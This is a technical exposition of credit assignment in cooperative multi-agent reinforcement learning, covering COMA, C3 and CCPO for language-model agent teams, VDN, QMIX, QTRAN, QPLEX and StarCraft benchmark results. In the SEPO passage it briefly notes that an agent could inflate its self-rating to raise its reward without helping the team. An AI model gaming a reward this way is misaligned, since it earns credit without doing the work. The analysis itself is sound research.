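The counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 percentage points. COMA came out ahead on all four maps, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap on all of them except the one with five wraiths, so its lead on the other three is less certain. On most maps, the central critic added more than the baseline did.

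Both baselines leave the expected update unchanged, so the gain must come from less noise or smaller errors in the estimates, not from a better objective. Foerster and colleagues also found that COMA trained more steadily than another method with a central critic. They attribute this to the advantage shrinking as an agent comes to choose one action almost every time. If A takes 99 percent of the time and B is ready, the baseline is 3.02, so taking has an advantage of only −0.02.

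On the last map, COMA did worse on average than the hand-written rule, and its best run won 65 percent of battles, about the same as the rule. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes that COMA was very influential but few people still use it, because newer methods tend to do better.

### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the critic outputs $\hat{Q}$ instead of the true value $Q$. The baseline still drops out, since the proof never used its accuracy. The average update for agent $i$, with the state and its teammates' actions held fixed, becomes

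$$\sum_c \nabla \pi_i(c \mid h_i)\; \hat{Q}(s, c, a_{-i})$$

Errors in the critic therefore bias the update through the value of the agent's action, not through the baseline. An error cancels if it is the same for all the agent's actions, but one that differs between actions can reverse what the agent learns.

Suppose B is ready and A is equally likely to assist or take. The true values are 5 for assisting and 3 for taking, so the average update is $0.25 \times (5 - 3) = +0.5$. If the critic overestimates both by 10, the average update is still $+0.5$. If the critic's estimate is correct for taking but only 2.5 for assisting, the average update is $0.25 \times (2.5 - 3) = -0.125$, and A learns to take. Averaging over more episodes with the same critic doesn't help, because the error is in the expected update.

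A designer can avoid this bias by using the observed return as the first term and the critic only for the baseline, much as Castellini and colleagues do with rewards. The drawback is that the observed return includes all the randomness of later steps, which the critic would have averaged out.

Errors are most likely for actions that the agent rarely tries, because the critic learns from the joint actions that the team took. COMA gives each action a minimum probability, which falls from 0.5 to 0.02 divided by the number of actions over the first 750 episodes. With ten actions, the minimum falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, at which point an action at the minimum comes up about once in 500 decisions and a pair of such actions by two agents about once in 250,000. For joint actions the team hasn't taken, the critic has to generalize from similar cases.

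This can reinforce itself. If the critic undervalues a rare action, the agent tries it even less, and the critic gets less evidence to correct its estimate. This could happen to assisting in the take/assist game, because its value depends on a teammate's action that may also be rare. Foerster and colleagues tested critics with different structures and found that the main obstacle to larger teams was exploration, not the size of the central critic.

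### What the critic should know when agents see only part of the state

COMA's critic can take the whole state as input, but its agents choose actions from their own histories. Amato argues that a critic that uses the state but not the histories is biased and can be arbitrarily bad.

A standard test problem called Dec-Tiger shows why. Two agents face two doors, and a tiger is behind one of them. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen for a noisy clue about where the tiger is. The only states are tiger on the left and tiger on the right, so a critic that takes only the state as input can assign only two values. Agents that have heard ten clues pointing the same way are much better off than agents that have heard none, but the critic assigns both the same value because the state is the same. Listening therefore earns no credit, and Amato concludes that the agents would learn to open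 a door without listening first.

The baseline still adds no bias here, because given its history, the agent draws its action independently of the hidden state. The bias comes from the value term, which averages over histories that the agent should treat differently.

The remedy is to give the critic the joint history as well as the state. Averaged over the states that are possible given a history, its estimates then equal the correct value of that history:

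$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[Q(h, s, a)\big]$$

Amato reports that critics of this kind often perform best, although they make the agents' updates noisier. The critic in the StarCraft experiment received the state and the evaluated agent's current observation, but not its history. Amato notes that state-based critics can work well in tasks where agents see nearly everything they need, and gives a later StarCraft benchmark as an example of such a task. Good results in these battles are therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a task like Dec-Tiger.

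### How the noise grows with the size of the team

Agents can also be trained on the team reward without a central critic, if each has its own critic that estimates the value of its action averaged over whatever its teammates do. Amato explains that under mild assumptions both kinds of critic give the same expected update. An agent's own critic goes out of date as its teammates learn. A central critic stays valid for longer, but it is harder to train in large teams and makes the updates noisier because its input includes the teammates' actions, which vary.

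*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* puts a limit on that extra noise, assuming that the critics are exact. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the largest amount by which agent $j$ can change the team's expected return through its own action, compared with its average action, and let $B_i$ be the largest size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. Without a baseline, the variance of agent $i$'s update under a central critic exceeds the variance under its own critic by at most

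$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \epsilon_j^2$$

Every teammate adds a term, so the limit grows linearly with the size of the team. With COMA's baseline, the excess is at most

$$\frac{B_i^2\, \epsilon_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which doesn't depend on the number of teammates.

In the game where each of 101 agents adds 1 to the team reward or subtracts 1 from it, every $\epsilon$ is 1. If each agent is equally likely to do either, $B_i$ is 0.5 for a policy with one parameter, and $\gamma$ is 0 because there is only one step. The limit is then 25 without a baseline and 0.25 with COMA's baseline. The teammates' 100 contributions appear in both terms of COMA's advantage and cancel, as they do in a difference reward.

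The baseline removes this noise because the teammates' total enters the agent's update only as a multiplier on the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's own sampled action. In the take/assist game, the noise from B remains because B's readiness changes which of A's actions is better.

COMA's baseline is also not the quietest possible one. It weights the value of each action by the action's probability, but a rare action causes a much larger change in the policy when the agent does pick it. The variance is smallest if the weights take this into account:

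$$b^*(s, a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\,Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})\; \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2\,\big]}$$

Computing the gradient's size over a whole neural network for every action would be slow, so the paper uses only the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, one per action. It illustrates the result using an agent with three actions.

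| Action | Probability | Value | Weight in the optimal baseline | Signal with COMA's baseline (11.7) | Signal with the optimal baseline (43.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 | +88.3 | +56.3 |

With COMA's baseline, the agent gets a very large update the one time in ten it tries the third action and small updates otherwise. The optimal baseline evens these out, which lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673. The average update stays the same and favors the third action.

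The researchers added the optimal baseline to COMA and to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. With five runs per task, the baseline made COMA's training more stable and raised its reward on three of the easier StarCraft maps. On one harder map, it raised MAPPO's win rate from zero to 90 percent. In a battle with 27 agents, it reduced variation in the size of the gradient by about 40 percent. The gains may be smaller for MAPPO in normal use, because the researchers left out its usual way of estimating advantages to make the comparison even. Still, the result on the harder map shows that a change in noise alone can determine whether a team learns a task.

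### Replacing one message in a team of language models

COMA's critic compares all of an agent's actions. When the agents are language models and an action is a whole message, there are far too many alternatives to list. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead samples a few alternatives and lets the team continue to the end from each one.

C3 samples $n$ alternatives for the same point in the record and can run each one several times. The credit for alternative $j$ is its average reward $\hat{Q}_j$ minus that of the other alternatives:

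$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}_k$$

This formula applies when every alternative gets the same number of runs. Only the record before the message stays fixed. Later agents write new messages in response to each alternative, because their responses are part of the message's effect.

Suppose a planner writes a plan for solving a math problem and a solver writes the solution, and the team gets a reward of 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The planner writes two plans, and the solver writes four solutions from each. If three solutions from the first plan are right and one from the second is, the plans average 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its average minus the other's, so the credits are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. The same eight solutions also give the solver its credit, which is each solution's reward minus the average reward of the other three from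 the same plan. Under the first plan, a right solution gets $1 - 2/3 = +0.33$ and the wrong one gets $0 - 1 = -1$. Under the second plan, the right solution gets $+1$ and each wrong one gets $-0.33$. The solver thus gets more credit for a right solution from the worse plan and a smaller penalty for a wrong one.

The subtracted average leaves out the message under evaluation and depends only on messages and runs that the message didn't influence, so it is a valid baseline. Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is an unbiased estimate of the message's advantage. The method uses no critic, so it has no critic error. The proof requires a complete record, except that the team can redraw anything random, such as a search engine's results, which adds noise.

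Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by using a learned critic. With a 4-billion-parameter model, they ran each alternative message 16 times to estimate its value, then compared the resulting ranking with each method's ranking. On a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation, C3 with four runs per message scored 0.69. A second set of 16 runs scored 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score available. A critic trained on C3's own runs scored 0.29, and two or four times as much training data didn't close the gap. The test covers one task and one critic design, but it shows that a learned critic can be much worse than repeated runs at comparing actions, which is what COMA needs its critic to do.

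### What C3 costs and gains

The noise in a C3 credit has no term for the number of agents. If a designer spends $M$ runs on one message and spreads them over $n$ alternatives, the variance from those runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n^2}{M\,(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward for a given alternative. With eight runs, it is $0.5\,\sigma^2$ for two alternatives and $1.14\,\sigma^2$ for eight. Using two alternatives gives the least noise per credit, but only one comparison.

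With a fixed total of eight runs per problem, a team that writes five or more messages has fewer than two alternatives for each, so C3 can't compare them. More runs don't fully solve this, because the differences in value between alternatives can also shrink as the team grows. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. For the opening message, agreement was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, so its alternatives have nearly the same value.

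Crediting every message separately also takes much more computation as the team grows. With four alternatives per message and four runs for each alternative, a team of two writes 24 messages per problem. A chain of ten writes 760, because changing an early message means rerunning every agent after it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this growth in computation as the method's main limitation.

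C3 can nevertheless take little compute in small teams. A tree of two plans with four solutions each contains 10 messages, while eight separate runs of the team contain 16. Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. All three started from the same model and had eight runs per problem.

| Two-agent team | Before training | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
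|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 math problems, up to 512 tokens per message | not reported | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| 500 math problems, up to 2,048 tokens | 88.5% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| AMC competition problems, up to 2,048 tokens | 75.8% | 78.3% | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Training tokens, up to 2,048 tokens | none | 192 million | 214 million | 120 million |

The first row averages five training runs per method, and the other rows each use one run per method. MAGRPO's training collapsed late in the longer setting, so its accuracy figures for that setting are from before the collapse.

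C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO in the first row is much larger than the variation between training runs, but with longer messages its lead on the same 500 problems is half a point. The untrained team allowed long messages also did better than any trained team limited to 512 tokens. Some of the large gain may therefore come from agents learning to fit a solution into the shorter limit, which they learned better with C3 than with the other methods. C3 still used fewer training tokens than MAPPO in a team of three, 418 million to 616 million.

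### Removing the message instead

CCPO, from Li and colleagues, rewards a Thinker by how much it improves on a Solver working alone. This comparison is coarser because it doesn't sample other messages the Thinker could have written. For each problem, CCPO runs the pair four times and the Solver alone four times, which takes 12 messages instead of the 8 needed to run only the pair.

Subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the Thinker's objective unchanged, as Li and colleagues prove, and it reduces noise only if the solo result is closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. They then apply a step that the proof doesn't cover. They rescale the difference and squash it through a curve that flattens large values. Squashing can change an objective, but it does no harm when answers are simply right or wrong. Let $R$ be the pair's score and $S$ the Solver's score alone, each 0 or 1, let $q$ be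 the chance that the pair succeeds after a given message, and let $f$ be the increasing function that rescales and squashes. The Thinker's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(R - S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(-S)] + q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f(1 - S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(-S)]\big)$$

The term in parentheses is positive and the same for every message about that problem, so the message most likely to succeed still earns the most.

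The Solver learns from a mixture of the pair's score and its own solo score. The weight on the pair's score is 0.5 if the Thinker has not helped on average, and it rises as the Thinker's record improves. The solo score comes from a separate run, so it can't depend on the answer the Solver gave in the team run and only adds noise to the training signal for that answer. The solo score could change the Solver's goal only if the Solver also learned from its solo answers.

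Li and colleagues removed the Thinker's messages at test time to check whether the trained Solvers used them. Accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 61.0 to 56.4 percent for one model, from 53.4 to 52.0 for another and from 77.6 to 76.0 for a third. The messages helped, but the Solvers reached most of their accuracy without them. The Thinker therefore had little credit to earn, which may partly explain CCPO's small gains. Each result comes from one training run.

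When CCPO or a similar method can't restore the earlier situation, it has to estimate what would have happened. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, recommends labeling credits based on such estimates as proxies unless someone has checked them against real replays. It describes C3 as one of these methods, in which a language model imagines how the run would have gone, but Chen and colleagues' C3 procedure reruns the team.

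Li and colleagues also tested a method that does change the objective. In SEPO, the Thinker and the Solver each rate themselves and each other. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings can raise or lower that reward by up to about 0.2. An agent with a higher rating gains more from a success and loses more from a failure. So if the pair succeeds more often than it fails, an agent can raise its average reward by rating itself generously, without helping the team. Li and colleagues offer no guarantee for SEPO and keep the ratings' influence small so that correctness dominates. On the 500 problems, SEPO scored 87.0 percent with one model, the same as the team reward. With another model, it scored 59.2 percent, compared with 57.8 for the team reward.

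## How does value decomposition divide a team's value among its agents?

COMA trains one critic for the team and a separate policy for each agent. In value decomposition, each agent instead learns a value for every action available to it and picks the action with the highest value. A formula combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's return, and training compares only that combined estimate with the team reward. No agent receives its own reward, so the reward weights stay equal, and any division of credit among the agents is a by-product of fitting the combined estimate.

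### One sum, many networks

These methods build on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(h, a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then chooses the best actions from there on. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

where $h'$ is the history after the step. During training, the agent usually takes its highest-valued action but picks at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, so that it keeps trying alternatives. The algorithm stores past episodes and trains on them many times. COMA has to collect fresh episodes for each update, because its gradient describes only the current policies.

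A team could treat its joint action as one large action, but five agents with ten actions each would have 100,000 joint actions to compare at every step. An agent that sees only its own history also couldn't work out the best joint action by itself. The value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues avoids both problems by assuming that the team's value is a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

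Each $Q_i$ is the output of a network that takes in only agent $i$'s history. Training minimizes the squared error of the sum:

$$\Big(r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i^-(h_i', a_i') - \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)\Big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the team reward, and $Q_i^-$ comes from an older copy of the network, which the algorithm updates only occasionally to keep the target steady. The largest possible sum is the sum of each agent's largest value, so the algorithm compares 50 values instead of 100,000. After training, each agent needs only its own network.

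When the team's value is the sum of the agents' values, a single error corrects every agent's value by the same amount. If all values start at 0, A assists, B is ready and the team earns 5, the values of "assist" and "ready" rise equally. The credit given to different actions diverges only over many attempts, as some actions occur alongside good results more often than others.

This can be much faster than each agent learning alone. In the game with 101 agents, an agent learning alone from the team reward needs 1,600 attempts. VDN's sum fits this game exactly because the agents' contributions add up. The game has 102 unknown numbers (a gap for each agent and one overall level) and no noise, so about 102 varied attempts determine them. A neural network trained in small steps needs more attempts, but no agent has to average out the effects of the other 100.

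### The condition that lets agents act separately

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that makes such values usable. The Individual-Global-Max condition requires that

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{tot}(h, a) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

The condition is that if each agent picks the action with its highest individual value, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. This always holds when the team value is the sum of the individual values.

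The condition concerns only which action scores highest, so the $Q_i$ don't have to measure anything in particular. Amato notes that each one is strictly a utility and not a value, since it doesn't estimate any specific expected return. A designer could add 10 to all of A's utilities and subtract 10 from all of B's without changing the sum or either agent's choice. The condition also doesn't guarantee an accurate team value, so if the sum is a poor fit, the agents will agree on the best joint action according to a wrong estimate.

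### Fitting the take/assist game with a sum

The team reward in the take/assist game isn't a sum of one term per agent, because B's readiness is worth something only if A assists. VDN will therefore learn the sum with the smallest average squared error. If A assists with probability $q$ and B is independently ready with probability $p$, that sum is the average team reward given A's action, plus the average given B's action, minus the overall average.

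The average is 3 when A takes and $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ when A assists, so A's value gap between assisting and taking is

$$(1 + 4p) - 3 = 4p - 2$$

By the same reasoning, B's average is $4q$ higher when it is ready than when it is idle. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the averages are 4.2 for assisting, 3 for taking, 4 for being ready, 2 for being idle and 3.6 overall.

| | Team reward | VDN's closest sum |
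|---|---|---|
| A assists, B ready | 5 | 4.6 |
| A assists, B idle | 1 | 2.6 |
| A takes, B ready | 3 | 3.4 |
| A takes, B idle | 3 | 1.4 |

Every entry is wrong, but the best joint action is still correct. One way to split the sum gives A values of 2.4 for assisting and 1.2 for taking, and B values of 2.2 for being ready and 0.2 for being idle. When A assists a ready B, their shares are then 2.4 and 2.2, although in the game itself A earns 1 and B earns 4. Training fits the sum of the shares to the team's total, and nothing ties each share to what that agent contributed.

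A's gap of $4p - 2$ is also its expected difference reward for assisting when the default action is "take". That reward is $+2$ with probability $p$ and $-2$ with probability $1-p$, so it averages $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$. VDN produces this gap without computing a counterfactual or choosing a default.

The gaps are also the slopes that trapped the policy-gradient learners when A nearly always took and B was nearly always idle. VDN can escape because each agent picks its highest-valued action, however small that action's lead. If both agents explore at random 5 percent of the time, A assists in 2.5 percent of attempts, which gives being ready a lead of $4 \times 0.025 = 0.1$ for B. Once the estimates are precise enough to show this lead, B switches to being ready almost all the time, and A's gap jumps to 1.9. A policy-gradient learner in B's place would shift toward being ready only in proportion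 to the 0.1.

### Why the shares are averaged difference rewards

The match with the difference reward is not special to this game. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what a sum converges to in each round of training, when the algorithm fits it to a fixed set of targets $y$. If every agent sees the full state $s$, the solution is

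$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[y(s, a)\big] + w_i(s)$$

where the averages run over the actions in the training data, and the $w_i$ are arbitrary numbers that add up to zero across the agents. The first term is the average result when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, and the second is built from the average result over everything the team did. Apart from the factor $(n-1)/n$, their difference is the aristocrat utility, averaged over what the teammates do.

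The factor makes the shares add up to the total. If every joint action earned 1, each agent's difference reward would be 0, but VDN gives each agent $1/n$. A constant gap like this doesn't affect a policy gradient, but it matters in Q-learning because the total is part of the target for the previous step.

The target also carries later rewards back to the action that caused them. In the two-step example, the target for preparing is 10 and the target for collecting is 1, so A learns to prepare, which it didn't do when trained on summed step-by-step difference rewards.

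The formula requires that the agents chose their actions independently when the data was collected, that every action had some chance of being tried, and that each agent's observation reveals the whole state. Real tasks rarely meet all of these conditions. Wang and colleagues doubt that a general formula exists without such conditions.

They also found that fitting a sum can make training unstable. The error in the sum's best value enters the next training target, though it fades under heavy discounting. In a two-agent, two-state task they constructed, the error grows without limit when the agents' data comes from random actions and $\gamma$ is above 0.8. If the data instead comes from agents that mostly follow their current values and explore little, at least one stable solution gives the best policy.

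Experiments on nine StarCraft II battles support the warning about data. Wang and colleagues trained a VDN team, saved all its experience and then trained new teams on that fixed data, giving each agent the full state to match the theory. New VDN teams did poorly, although a VDN team had produced the data. QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent team values that aren't sums of the agents' values, did much better.

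### QMIX and the rising mixture

A sum isn't the only formula that satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, requires only that the team's value never fall when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

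This is enough because switching one agent to the action it values most can't lower that agent's value, and so can't lower the team's. Starting from any joint action, switching each agent in turn leads to the joint action in which every agent takes the action it values most, so no joint action has a higher team value.

QMIX meets the requirement with a small mixing network that takes in the agents' values and outputs $Q_{tot}$. Its weights can't be negative. A second set of networks computes those weights from the full state, so the mixture can change with the situation in any way, while always rising with each agent's value. The loss has the same form as VDN's:

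$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{tot}^-(h', a', s') - Q_{tot}(h, a, s)\big)^2$$

QMIX corrects each agent's value by the team's error times the slope of the mixture with respect to that value. In VDN, which adds the values together, every slope is 1. In QMIX, an agent whose value barely affects the total in the current state receives a small correction. The mixing network is needed only during training, after which each agent acts on its own values, as in VDN.

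QMIX still can't represent the take/assist game exactly. If A's value for assisting is at least as high as for taking, then the team's value when B is idle must also be at least as high for assisting, but assisting earns 1 and taking earns 3. If A instead values taking more, then the team's value when B is ready must be at least as high for taking, but taking earns 3 and assisting earns 5. The mixture can depend on the state, but the state doesn't include B's choice because B chooses at the same moment as A. Rashid and colleagues describe the general rule that QMIX can't fit a task perfectly if an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same step.

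A rising mixture must get one of A's two preferences wrong. It gives the two outcomes with an idle B the same value if it ranks assisting higher, and the two outcomes with a ready B the same value if it ranks taking higher. The closest mixture is the one with the smaller error, so A learns to assist when $p$ is above one half, as with VDN. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the closest mixture is as follows.

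| | Team reward | VDN's closest sum | QMIX's closest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A assists, B ready | 5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| A assists, B idle | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| A takes, B ready | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| A takes, B idle | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

QMIX learns the exact value of the best outcome, which is the value Q-learning passes back to earlier steps. Rashid and colleagues built a game to show why this matters. At the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games the pair plays next. In one, every joint action earns 7. In the other, the pair earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one of them does and 0 if neither does. VDN and QMIX were each trained on 5,000 episodes of purely random play.

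The closest sum for the second game gives the best outcome a value of 6.5, since choosing B earns each agent 4.5 on average, the overall average is 2.5, and $4.5 + 4.5 - 2.5 = 6.5$. The trained VDN network gave 6.51. Its agents had learned to choose B in the second game, but agent 1 chose the first game because its value was about 7, and the team earned 7. QMIX learned a value of 8.00 for the second game and earned 8. Sums can therefore lead a team to a lower reward even where they rank the actions within each step correctly.

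### Games that no rising mixture can handle

In the take/assist game, the approximation still led to the best joint action once B was reliable. Son and colleagues used a game with penalties in which the approximation does not lead to the best joint action. Two agents each pick one of three actions.

| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks 1** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **A picks 2** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
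| **A picks 3** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Under random play, action 1 averages $-5.3$ and the others average $-4$, so an additive learner abandons the action that can lead to the payoff of 8. Agent A does better with action 1 only if agent B picks action 1 more than 37.5 percent of the time, and under random play B picks it 33 percent of the time. Once both agents favor the other actions, B picks it even less often. This is relative overgeneralization again, and neither VDN nor QMIX found the payoff of 8.

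QTRAN did. It trains a separate, unrestricted network for the team's value $Q$, and requires the sum of the agents' values to agree with it only at the top. For the joint action $\bar a$ in which each agent follows its own values, the sum plus a correction $V(h)$ must equal $Q$. For every other joint action, it must be at least as large:

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(h) \;\ge\; Q(h, a), \quad \text{with equality at } a = \bar a$$

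If this holds, $\bar a$ is the best joint action, because any other joint action's true value is at most its sum, which is at most the sum at $\bar a$. In the take/assist game, A could value assisting at 2 and taking at 1, and B could value being ready at 3 and being idle at 2. Assisting a ready B then has a sum of 5 and a true reward of 5, taking with B ready has 4 and 3, assisting an idle B has 4 and 1, and taking with B idle has 3 and 3. The sum overstates the reward for two outcomes, but assisting a ready B still has the highest sum.

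The agents' networks can't enforce these inequalities by design, so QTRAN adds penalties to the loss. One loss term trains the unrestricted network on the usual target, a second penalizes any gap between the sum and $Q$ at $\bar a$, and a third penalizes sums that fall below $Q$ at other joint actions. Son and colleagues found that QTRAN's lead over VDN and QMIX grew as a task punished failed cooperation more heavily. In harder settings the penalties enforce the inequalities only approximately. Rashid and colleagues tuned QTRAN's penalty strengths and network design on three StarCraft II battles, but it still barely beat agents that learned separately on fairly easy battles. Amato adds that QTRAN's proof shows that its solutions satisfy the condition, but not that QTRAN can represent every task that satisfies it.

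Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, built the condition into the network instead. For each agent, QPLEX splits the value of an action into the value of the agent's best action, $V_i$, and the shortfall of the chosen action, $A_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the rest. The team's value is

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(h, a)\, A_i, \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

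The weights $\lambda_i$ are always positive, so no joint action has a higher value than the one in which every shortfall is zero. Because the weights can depend on the whole joint action, QPLEX can represent cases in which how much value the team loses from one agent's choice depends on another agent's choice.

In the take/assist game, for example, suppose $V_A + V_B = 5$, A has a shortfall of $-1$ when it takes, and B has a shortfall of $-1$ when it is idle. If A assists and B is ready, there is no shortfall and the team value is 5. If A takes and B is ready, a weight of 2 on A's shortfall gives 3. If A assists and B is idle, a weight of 4 on B's shortfall gives 1. If A takes and B is idle, a weight of 1 on each shortfall gives 3. The decomposition represents all four outcomes exactly.

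Wang and colleagues proved that methods able to represent every value function that meets the condition converge to the best policy from any dataset that includes every joint action, provided each agent's observation reveals the state. In large teams most joint actions never come up, so this guarantee is of limited use in practice. Wang and colleagues also warn that QPLEX may scale less well than a plain sum of the agents' values.

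Weighted QMIX keeps the rising mixture but counts errors on promising joint actions more heavily than errors on poor ones, so the mixture fits the best outcomes more accurately and the rest less accurately. Amato reports that some weighting always recovers the best policy, but that the convergence proof covers only an idealized version of the method in which agents see the full state.

### What the agents learned to do

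Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on pairs of agents in small mazes. In one task, the agents start at opposite ends of a map with narrow corridors and have to pass each other to reach their goals. In a carrying task, the best plan is for one agent to return with an object just as the other reaches the pickup point. In a third task, a wall of lemons blocks the apples. One agent adds 10 to the team's reward for each apple it eats and subtracts 10 for each lemon, while the other adds or subtracts only 1. The team does best if the agent with the smaller penalty eats a path through the lemons and leaves the apples to its partner.

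They compared nine designs over seven versions of these tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. On average, every design that used value decomposition did better than both agents learning separately from the team reward and a single network choosing the joint action. Having the agents share one network fixed the lazy-agent problem in the carrying game, but it made learning harder in the apple task because one agent's values were ten times as large as the other's.

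In the carrying game, Sunehag and colleagues also looked at the two learned shares over time. The team received every reward as one number, but an agent's share rose just before it delivered an object, and the rewards mostly appeared in the share of the agent that had earned them. One would expect this in a game where the agents' rewards mostly add up. An agent can't see a distant teammate's delivery, so only the teammate's share can predict that reward.

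QMIX's agents learned more elaborate tactics than VDN's in StarCraft II. *QMIX* (2018), the conference paper that introduced the method, compares it with VDN and with independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent runs Q-learning on the team reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In a battle with eight marines on each side, both VDN and QMIX arranged their units in a semicircle to hit the approaching enemy from the sides. In a battle with two long-range Stalkers and three close-combat Zealots on each side, VDN's units ran left and then attacked whatever came into range. QMIX's Zealots blocked the enemy Zealots, which are especially dangerous to Stalkers, while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance.

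Early in training, VDN and IQL both learned the simple tactic of attacking the first visible enemy, then lost it as the agents experimented with movement. VDN recovered by learning to combine small movements with firing, but IQL did not, and its results stayed unstable because each agent's environment kept changing as the others learned.

### Which method wins, and why

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) turned battles like these into a public benchmark in 2019. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues ran IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX five times on each battle in a version with 14 battles and up to 27 agents. The opponent was the game's own program on a very difficult setting. Each agent sees units within a radius of nine and can shoot within a radius of six. The table gives the median percentage of test battles won late in training. The last column gives the results for a fixed rule in which the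 whole team attacks the closest enemy until it dies. The averages are simple means over the 14 battles.

| Battle | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 19.1 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
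| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings a side | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |

All four methods train every agent on the team reward, so the differences in this table come from how well each method estimates what an agent's action was worth and how efficiently it uses its data. VDN differs from IQL mainly in training the sum of the agents' values on the team reward, while IQL trains each agent's value on it separately. That change raised the average from 31 to 53 percent, but it did not help everywhere. In the battle of 24 units a side, IQL won 99 percent, and the other methods did worse, with widely varying results.

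QMIX's 12-point average lead over VDN comes mostly from the last three rows of the table, which account for 154 of the 166 percentage points that separate the two methods across all 14 battles. They are close on most of the other battles, and VDN did better on two. With only five runs per battle, these small gaps mean little.

Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on three battles and found that its ability to represent more than sums explained little of its lead over VDN. The mixtures it learned were close to linear for nearly all of each battle. When they removed the curved part of the mixing network but kept its two layers, so that it could learn only weighted sums, it did almost as well as the full QMIX. A version with a single linear layer did worse on the harder battles, because gradient descent learns the same weighted sums faster with two layers than with one. Letting the mixture depend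 on the full state also helped, though adding a state term to VDN's sum recovered only part of the gap.

Network design therefore explains much of QMIX's advantage over VDN. Giving VDN's agents an extra layer improved its results considerably in the battle of 10 units against 12, although VDN still did worse than QMIX. QMIX's nonlinear mixing clearly helped in only one of the three battles, the one with two Colossi, and only slightly.

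Rashid and colleagues also rebuilt COMA's critic to resemble QMIX's networks, but its results on two battles hardly changed. They attribute COMA's low scores mainly to data use. COMA trains on eight episodes and then discards them, while the Q-learning methods draw repeatedly on the latest 5,000. In the original COMA experiments, on an earlier version of StarCraft, COMA beat agents with separate critics, but those agents also used each episode only once. The SMAC comparison therefore reflects both how each method assigns credit and how often it reuses data, so COMA's score is poor evidence about its counterfactual baseline.

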